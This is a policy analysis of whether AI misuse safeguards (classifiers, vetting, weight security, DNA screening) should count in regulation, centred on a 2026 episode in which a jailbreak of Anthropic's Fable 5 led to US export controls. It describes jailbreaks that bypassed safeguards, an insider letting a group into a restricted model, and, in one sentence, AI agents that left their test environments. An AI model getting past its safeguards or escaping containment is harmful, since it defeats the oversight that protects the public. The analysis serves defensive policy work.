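Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, developers cannot use safeguards to argue that a model falls outside the systemic-risk class in the EU's AI Act. Article 52 of the Act lets the developer of a model over the threshold argue that the model does not present systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics". Those words might seem to cover a strong filter, but the guidelines accept only arguments about the model's capabilities. A developer could therefore cite poor benchmark results, but not an excellent classifier. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the class. The Act's factors for that decision include the model's size, training data, test results and number of users, but not its safeguards.

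Safeguards do count towards the duties that follow. Under the EU's code of practice, a developer defines tiers of risk mainly by what a model can do, then decides whether the risk remaining after its safeguards is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for several kinds of error, including the chance that someone gets round the safeguards or disables them. The margin works like a haircut on collateral, except that the developer chooses its size. The safeguards must also withstand attacks such as jailbreaks and hostile fine-tuning, to a degree that suits how the developer releases the model. A sample policy from METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, shows how a developer might put most of this into practice.

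The code normally requires developers to bring in independent evaluators. Its one substantial exemption lets them skip this step if a new model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed. A developer that weakened the new model's safeguards would have trouble claiming that it was as safe.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, counts the operations used for fine-tuning and other later changes toward a model's computation threshold, so training a model to refuse requests moves it slightly closer to that threshold. Developers above the threshold with annual revenue of more than $500 million must publish a policy that explains how they apply safeguards and how they judge, before release, whether the safeguards are good enough. They may not make materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risks, so a company that claimed to use a classifier it had switched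 off could be fined.

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach, but an earlier version would have made safeguards much more important. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of any model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". A developer could have argued that its safeguards made the risk reasonable, and the state would have had to judge that claim. Lawmakers dropped the ban before the act took effect.

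### What the companies' own policies do

OpenAI once gave its models lower risk ratings for having safeguards, but later stopped. The December 2023 first version of its Preparedness Framework rated each model twice for each kind of danger, once without safeguards and once with them. OpenAI would release a model only if the second rating was "medium" or lower. Good enough filters could therefore lower a model's biology rating from "high" to "medium".

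In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the double rating with two capability levels, High and Critical. A model at High needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. The safeguards do not lower the model's level. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 even though, as Axios reports, it was the company's first model to reach its highest level for cyber risk.

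A well-guarded model can be sold under either version. If its safeguards failed, its published rating would be wrong under the first version, and anyone who had relied on it would need to be told. Under the second, the rating would still describe what the model can do.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its Responsible Scaling Policy worked much like the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the policy's threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons, so it applied the stronger safeguards that the threshold required. It has since rewritten the policy.

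In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, describes an emerging consensus among its members on capability thresholds for cyber risk. It adds that companies must weigh the benefits to defenders, because the skills that help attackers find flaws also help defenders find them. A filter that blocks attackers' requests is likely to block some defenders' requests too. In June 2026 Anthropic tried to avoid this problem by releasing one model in two forms.

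### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), on 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Both products ran on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. It writes that Fable 5 "provides no such unique offensive capabilities" and attributes this to its safeguards. In effect, the company was claiming that one of two copies of the same weights was less hazardous because it had stronger safeguards.

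Anthropic protected Fable 5 with refusal training, classifiers and later analysis of usage for signs of misuse. It set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless but close to dangerous ones, and called this band of requests the safety margin. According to a company statement that thezvi quotes in *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours before release without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also kept customers' data for 30 days so that it could study any jailbreaks that appeared.

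Within three days of the release, the government learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter restricting access to two of its AI models, according to *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in Business Standard. The letter barred Anthropic from giving the models to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Violations could bring criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick cited laws on civilian technology that an enemy's military could use for intelligence, but he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had no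 reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The government's reasons reached the public mostly through unnamed officials. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, one told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to hold the models back. The official said Fable 5 had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. Others complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and had released the model before the government could set up the clearinghouse for software flaws that the June order required. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a senior official's view that the company's response to concerns about the release had led to the controls.

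Anthropic thought the order was disproportionate. It said the demonstration it had reviewed exposed only a few minor, already known flaws. In its later tests, several weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify every flaw in Amazon's report. Every model it tested, including Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, could also produce the one demonstration of an attack. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

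More than 100 security specialists and technology executives took Anthropic's side in an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director. According to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, they argued that the models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely good, and that the controls took the best tools away from defenders while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, many security professionals had dismissed its safeguards as excessive.

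Some commentators feared that the government would require a model that nobody could jailbreak. No published document contains that demand, and The Decoder raises it only as a possibility. It argues that anyone who works closely with AI models knows that people can get past their safeguards, so the useful questions are how serious a breach is and how quickly the developer responds. Anthropic had written at launch that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks was probably impossible. But The Decoder also notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2023 that a jailbreak could one day be a matter of "life or death", so officials had some reason to take this jailbreak seriously.

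Anthropic and the government spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report, and says the technique now fails more than 99 percent of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, the service passes it to the weaker Opus 4.8. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised to give officials early access to future models and their safeguards, to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and to set aside computing power for government tests. The government allowed Mythos 5 back for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Customers got Fable 5 back the next day, after 19 days without it.

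The outside evidence on Fable 5's safeguards is favourable but limited. Anthropic reports in its announcement that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new versions and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". FAR.AI, which had no part in the dispute, found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in the tests behind *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

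The 99 percent figure covers one technique, which an attacker can keep retrying until something gets through. Anthropic says that what does get through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. If so, a success would matter little, but the blocking rate doesn't measure how detailed the answers are.

### How one jailbreak cancelled the credit

Fable 5 could go on public sale only because of its safeguards, so the episode is the closest thing so far to a real test of credit for safeguards. That credit went from full to nothing in three days. When a bank's collateral falls in value, the bank loses part of its credit and can ask the borrower for more collateral. Anthropic could not lose only part of its credit, because nobody had agreed in advance how much a partial failure should reduce it.

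The two sides also seem to have disagreed about what counts as a failure. Anthropic compared the jailbroken model with other models already on sale and found that the attacker gained nothing. Officials appear to have looked at the filter itself. If a filter is all that separates the public from Mythos 5, any hole in it raises the question of what else might get through. Anthropic answered that a narrow jailbreak usually reaches only the safety margin, where the requests are mostly harmless. That is plausible, and thousands of hours of testing support it, but the public had only the company's word and some agreement from officials to go on. A rule that credited such a margin would need an independent check of how far each new jailbreak reached into the dangerous requests.

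The order banned access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not tell which customers were foreign, so every American customer lost access too. Identity checks, a safeguard the company lacked, might have let it keep serving Americans. Officials also let Mythos 5 return before Fable 5, although Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. They may have trusted a short list of known customers more than a filter, or found a list of American organisations easier to approve under export law.

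Withdrawal worked only because Anthropic hosted both models. It also showed that the developer of a hosted model can lose a product overnight if the product depends on credit for its safeguards.

The US decision to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable is a poor guide to how a careful regulator would behave. Transformer called it entirely arbitrary because the government had applied no formal test or agreed threshold. Anthropic and the administration were also already in conflict. The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable* reports that in March the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. The government may have acted out of real alarm, or partly because of that dispute, and the public record does not show which.

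### Scales for grading a jailbreak

Anthropic concluded that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. In July 2026 it published a draft scale for grading cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it had started to develop with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. To grade a breach, the company first had to specify what its classifiers were meant to stop, so the same post sorts requests into four groups. Anthropic aims to block all "prohibited" requests, such as building ransomware. It also aims to block all "high-risk dual use" requests, such as breaking into a system to test it, until it can tell honest professionals from criminals. It allows many "low-risk dual use" requests and does not intend to block "benign" ones, such as fixing known bugs.

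This partly addresses the problem that nobody has a complete list of what a model should refuse. However, Anthropic puts the search for software flaws in the high-risk group only if other widely available models could not easily find the same flaws, so a request can change groups when a competitor releases a better model.

The draft scale scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
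- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much effort does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack?
- How easily can someone find out about it?

The total gives a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is several times more serious than the one below. If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new, scoring stops at 0. Reviewers may raise the level, for example if the developer cannot fix the weakness soon, but they may not lower it.

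Anthropic illustrates the first question with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw just before then would have scored high, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw. By this reasoning, the Amazon jailbreak would also have scored zero, since Anthropic found that other models could do everything it had unlocked. Anthropic therefore wrote a scale on which the government's reason for shutting down its product scores very low. That does not make the scale wrong, but it gives regulators good reason to want a say in it.

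The Frontier Model Forum published its own scale in November 2026. Kumari, in *Explained*, lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the Forum's members. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Forum's scale also has four questions, each scored from 0 to 3.

| Score | What a 0 means | What a 3 means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing tools and models | About what a model without safeguards could do |
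| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can run it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a lot of money or special access | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the other two measure likelihood. The four scores together give a rating from low to critical, and the capability gain limits how far the other scores can move it in either direction. Developers should still deal with a jailbreak rated zero through their usual procedures. The scale is still a draft. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it before then.

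Both scales depend on a baseline that changes. If one developer releases a capable model with weak filters, or someone removes the refusals from a strong open-weight model, jailbreaks of every other model score lower because an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. This is a reasonable way to decide which breach to fix first, but it would be a bad basis for crediting safeguards, because a developer's safeguards would appear to improve whenever a competitor's got worse. Narrow jailbreaks also score lower on both scales, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that even limited ones can be dangerous in high-risk fields.

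A grade describes one known breach, so it cannot replace a failure rate. Suppose that in a year people find one critical jailbreak of one company's model and 40 low-rated jailbreaks of another's. The grades suggest that the first company had the most severe breach. They don't cover how many people used each jailbreak, how many attempts failed, or how long each one kept working, so a regulator could not tell from them which model was more likely to help a criminal on an average day.

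Dates would make the grades more useful. If three jailbreaks rated high or critical each stayed open for six days, the safeguard was seriously compromised for 18 days, or about 5 percent of the year. A regulator could set a limit on that share and reduce a developer's credit for exceeding it. The figure would still leave out jailbreaks that their finders kept secret, so a developer that paid researchers well for reports might look worse than one that received none.

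## Where the analogy still holds

Much of the trouble with filters is that they have to recognise dangerous requests, which can take many forms. Some protections avoid this problem and behave more like physical mitigants than refusal training does. A developer can keep the model on its own servers, choose who may use it and guard the weights against theft. Other organisations can stop a misuser at a later step, for example by refusing an order for synthetic DNA.

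### Hosting as containment

A water company can keep its chlorine in a guarded building and send customers only treated water. Similarly, a developer that hosts its model sends users its answers and keeps the weights. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of powerful models, the weights amount to a single computer file, and obtaining it is equivalent to having trained the model. Containing the hazard means controlling every copy of that file.

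Hosting also lets a developer widen access in steps. On 26 June 2026 OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the Trump administration (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Roughly 20 customers had access, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), and OpenAI planned a broader release within weeks. If testers had found a serious flaw in that time, OpenAI would have had only about 20 customers to cut off.

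The containment is incomplete because an AI agent with internet access can do damage elsewhere while its weights stay where they are, as the agents that left their test environments in 2026 showed.

### Vetted access

Account bans penalise failed attempts, whereas vetting determines who can make an attempt. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals. By April OpenAI was extending it to thousands of security workers and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026). Customers in the highest tiers got a model that refuses fewer security requests. OpenAI may restrict such models where it cannot see how they are used, for example when a customer reaches them through another company's platform.

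Developers disagree about how long the list of approved users should be. Gold (2026), in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model*, contrasts OpenAI, which opened its programme to vetted offices at every level of American government, with Anthropic, which kept Mythos within a small consortium. Suppose one user in 10,000 would misuse the model or let someone else in. On average, a list of 500 users would contain 0.05 such people, and a list of 50,000 would contain five. The longer list would also help many more hospitals and town councils find flaws in their own systems.

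In April 2026, members of a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, according to a Bloomberg report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). Fortune (2026) adds that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group kept using the model, though apparently not for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems. Physical security often fails in the same way, when someone with a legitimate key lets others in. The nuclear security rules allow for this by assuming that attackers may have an employee's help.

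Outsiders can check little of a developer's vetting. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI gave the full cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group that included the US government, but declined to name the organisations. Vetting and filters are also partly substitutes, because developers usually loosen the filters for customers they have vetted. An analyst who multiplied the two failure rates would be giving full credit to a filter that the developer had weakened.

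### Security around the weights

Protecting a model's weights is mostly ordinary security work. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) finds that existing national security guidance is relevant, but that there is considerable uncertainty about attacks specific to AI and how well the countermeasures work.

The usual yardstick for protecting model weights is a 2024 report by RAND, an American research institute, which sets five security levels by how capable an attacker each should stop. This resembles the design basis threat for nuclear plants. According to *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), which described the scheme shortly before RAND published it, level 5 requires that staff can reach the weights only from inside a room built for classified work, the network has no outside connection, the laboratory vets every piece of hardware that handles the weights, and a skilled team regularly tries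 to steal them. Taken literally, those terms would rule out a public chatbot, which has to receive requests from the internet.

Practice has fallen well short of that. According to *Certified Safe*, RAND found in 2024 that security at AI companies was insufficient and that even large investments might not stop the best-resourced states. Bengio and colleagues reported that at the start of 2026 some developers had committed to resisting criminal gangs and insiders, while others had made no public commitment. They expected that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would take years. In August OpenAI said it was strengthening the protection and encryption of its more capable models' weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from July, ranks defence against top-tier adversaries among the hardest problems in the field and proposes hardware that would enforce the protection.

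The absence of any publicly confirmed theft is weak evidence of a low failure rate. Suppose ten developers had each held dangerous models for three years without a known theft. By the rule of three, that record would show only that the chance of theft was below about 10 percent per developer per year, assuming any theft would have been noticed. A regulator would learn more by hiring a team to attempt a theft.

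### Barriers outside the model

A person who gets dangerous biological advice from a model still has to obtain materials. Some plans would require synthetic DNA, which specialist firms make to order. A careful firm compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it checks who the customer is and why they want the DNA. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses this screening as a model for the safeguards that AI companies should adopt.

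The US government issued its first final guidance on nucleic acid screening in 2010 and made compliance voluntary, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. By 2024, members of an industry consortium were screening an estimated 80 percent of the world's DNA synthesis, according to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024). A buyer who chose a supplier without thinking about screening would be screened about four times in five, but a determined buyer could look for a supplier in the remaining fifth.

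Tests of screening have produced very different results. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* describes a blind test by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in which every screening tool caught more than 95 percent of the sequences of concern. A barrier that misses fewer than one in 20 would earn credit in layer of protection analysis. But the biologist Kevin Esvelt told a Senate committee that his team, with the FBI's approval, had ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 firms, and 36 shipped them (Esvelt, 2024). NIST tested software on a baseline set of sequences, while Esvelt tested whole firms, which have to run the software, notice a warning and act on it. An AI developer's figures for its classifier alone also leave out these later steps.

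Screening and model safeguards have different owners, so a leak at an AI company does not disable screening. The two are not fully independent, though, because progress in AI weakens both. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes how Wittmann and colleagues used AI tools to design variants of dangerous proteins that screening software did not reliably detect. They disclosed the problem responsibly, and revised software did much better.

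In November 2026 the White House adopted a stricter policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, sets out its terms. Anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the desktop machines that make it, from suppliers that use screening software verified by NIST. NIST will also stage attacks on the software and the suppliers. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

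The policy does not cover privately funded buyers. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that American experts also told the magazine *Science* that the policy does not cover machines already in laboratories and that NIST may not get the money to enforce it. The rules apply only inside the United States, although Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks they could spread because foreign suppliers want access to the American market.

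DNA screening protects the public from misuse of every model, including open-weight ones, so it can't be used to tell which developer has been more careful. It also does nothing against cyberattacks, because a person with a working exploit doesn't have to go through a supplier to attack the target. The nearest outside barrier is the target's own effort to fix its software in time.

### The safeguards compared

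The entries below are judgements from the evidence, and another analyst could reasonably change several of them.

| Safeguard | Stays in place | Threat does not adapt | Failure rate is known | Fails independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training on open weights | No: anyone with a copy can remove it cheaply | No: one altered copy serves everyone | Yes, but it is close to 100% against those who try removal | No: the developer's other layers are usually gone too |
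| Filtered training data | Mostly: it survives copying but weakens under retraining | Partly: attackers can supply the missing text | No: estimates of the cost of undoing it vary enormously | Mostly: the gap in knowledge remains if a filter fails |
| Classifiers on a hosted model | Only while the developer runs them | No: people search for gaps and share them | Partly: for casual misuse, until the next update | Partly: they may share data, staff and servers with other layers |
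| Vetted access | Only while the developer keeps checking | Partly: attackers need a false identity or an insider | No: there are few public cases | Mostly: it fails through people, but often comes with looser filters |
| Weight security | Yes, with constant upkeep | No: thieves study it, but must get into a guarded system | No: thefts may go unnoticed | No: one theft strips away every hosted safeguard |
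| Outside barriers | Yes, whatever happens to the model | Partly: buyers can seek out careless suppliers | Partly: for the software, much less for whole firms | Mostly: other organisations run them, but better AI strains them |

### Terms on which a regulator could give credit

A safeguard that falls short on one condition might still earn credit if the rule made up for the shortfall. Researchers who write safety cases have come closest to working out how. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for a hypothetical hosted assistant that would be dangerous without its safeguards. The paper does not discuss regulatory credit, so what follows extends its argument.

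The method replaces the failure rate with the time an attacker loses. A red team tries to get a set of harmful requests answered, and the developer records how long each member takes. The developer then adds the time needed to replace banned accounts, which a separate team measures. Experts estimate how many potential attackers would persist that long. Suppose an attacker needs 20 days with the unguarded model and safeguards add 40 days. If half of potential attackers would persist for 20 days but only a tenth for 60, the safeguards cut the number who finish to a fifth. Finally, the developer subtracts the harm that people would have caused without the assistant.

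Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It covers only novices with less than $30,000 to spend, so a developer could not use it to claim protection against a state.

A regulator could give credit for safeguards only while the model stays on servers that the developer controls. This would address the safeguards' lack of permanence, since the developer could restore a weakened safeguard or shut the model down. Clymer and colleagues also limit their case to hosted models, but they assume that nobody outside the company is likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards, which is too optimistic if states want the weights. A sensible rule would therefore also require a minimum level of weight security. The rule would burden open-weight developers and their users, but a regulator could reduce that burden by giving credit for filtered training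 data in open models that pass a retraining test.

**For a fixed period, with retesting.** An expiry date keeps people from relying on outdated failure rates. Lee and colleagues also point out that people keep discovering what an AI model can do after its release. Clymer and colleagues describe a safety case as "an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification", and they prefer continuous testing to periodic testing because it is hard to estimate how a safeguard weakens between tests. If a full retest cost $200,000, monthly tests would cost $2.4 million a year, which a large developer could easily afford but a small one might not.

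A cap on the total credit for safeguards, however many layers there are, protects the public if the layers turn out to share a cause of failure. A developer might claim that three layers each miss one request in ten and multiply those rates to get one in 1,000. Under a tenfold cap, like the one for ordinary control software in chemical plants, the regulator would count the three layers together as missing one in ten. The regulator would also have to set the starting figure, which the cap on banks' insurance credit left to each bank. The drawback is that a developer gets no credit for a good fourth layer. Clymer and colleagues also warn that overly cautious evaluations can burden companies unnecessarily. The regulator could let a developer exceed the cap if independent testers attacked the whole service at once and found that it did better.

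A term requiring withdrawal after a serious breach limits the damage when attackers adapt. Clymer and colleagues give their hypothetical developer a month to fix a problem or restrict access. They simulated a universal jailbreak that defeated every safeguard at once. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable limit, because a novice would need a long time to use the model's help. They accept that a month is too slow for harms that someone could cause within days. Those harms probably include many cyberattacks.

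Sudden withdrawal harms people who did nothing wrong. Customers lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days, and Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, told reporters that almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the government's action, according to the Los Angeles Times. The threat of withdrawal could also discourage a developer from looking for its own jailbreaks, or from paying outsiders to report them. A regulator could reduce both problems by withdrawing credit in stages. The developer would immediately return to the full set of duties, but vetted customers would keep their access while the developer repaired the safeguard. The early return of Mythos 5 worked similarly.

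Under this term, safeguards count towards meeting the duties but never affect whether a model is designated. This doesn't make any of the four conditions hold, but it makes their failure less harmful, because the regulator still oversees the model when a safeguard breaks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company policy behind GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating already works this way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, similarly separates a safety case based on a model's inability to cause harm from one based on measures that control a capable model.

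Companies have less incentive to build safeguards that customers may dislike. OpenAI warned that Astra's protections might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). DNA suppliers face the same problem. Gammack, who heads one, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that suppliers who skip screening may win the order. He proposes mandatory screening for all of them, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June 2026 asking for the same, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

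A duty to have adequate safeguards would likewise give AI developers a reason to build them, even if safeguards didn't change a model's class. Some developers would do only the minimum, but a regulator could reward those who do more with longer gaps between retests. If a safeguard then failed, the developer would go back to frequent testing, and nobody would have to reclassify the model.
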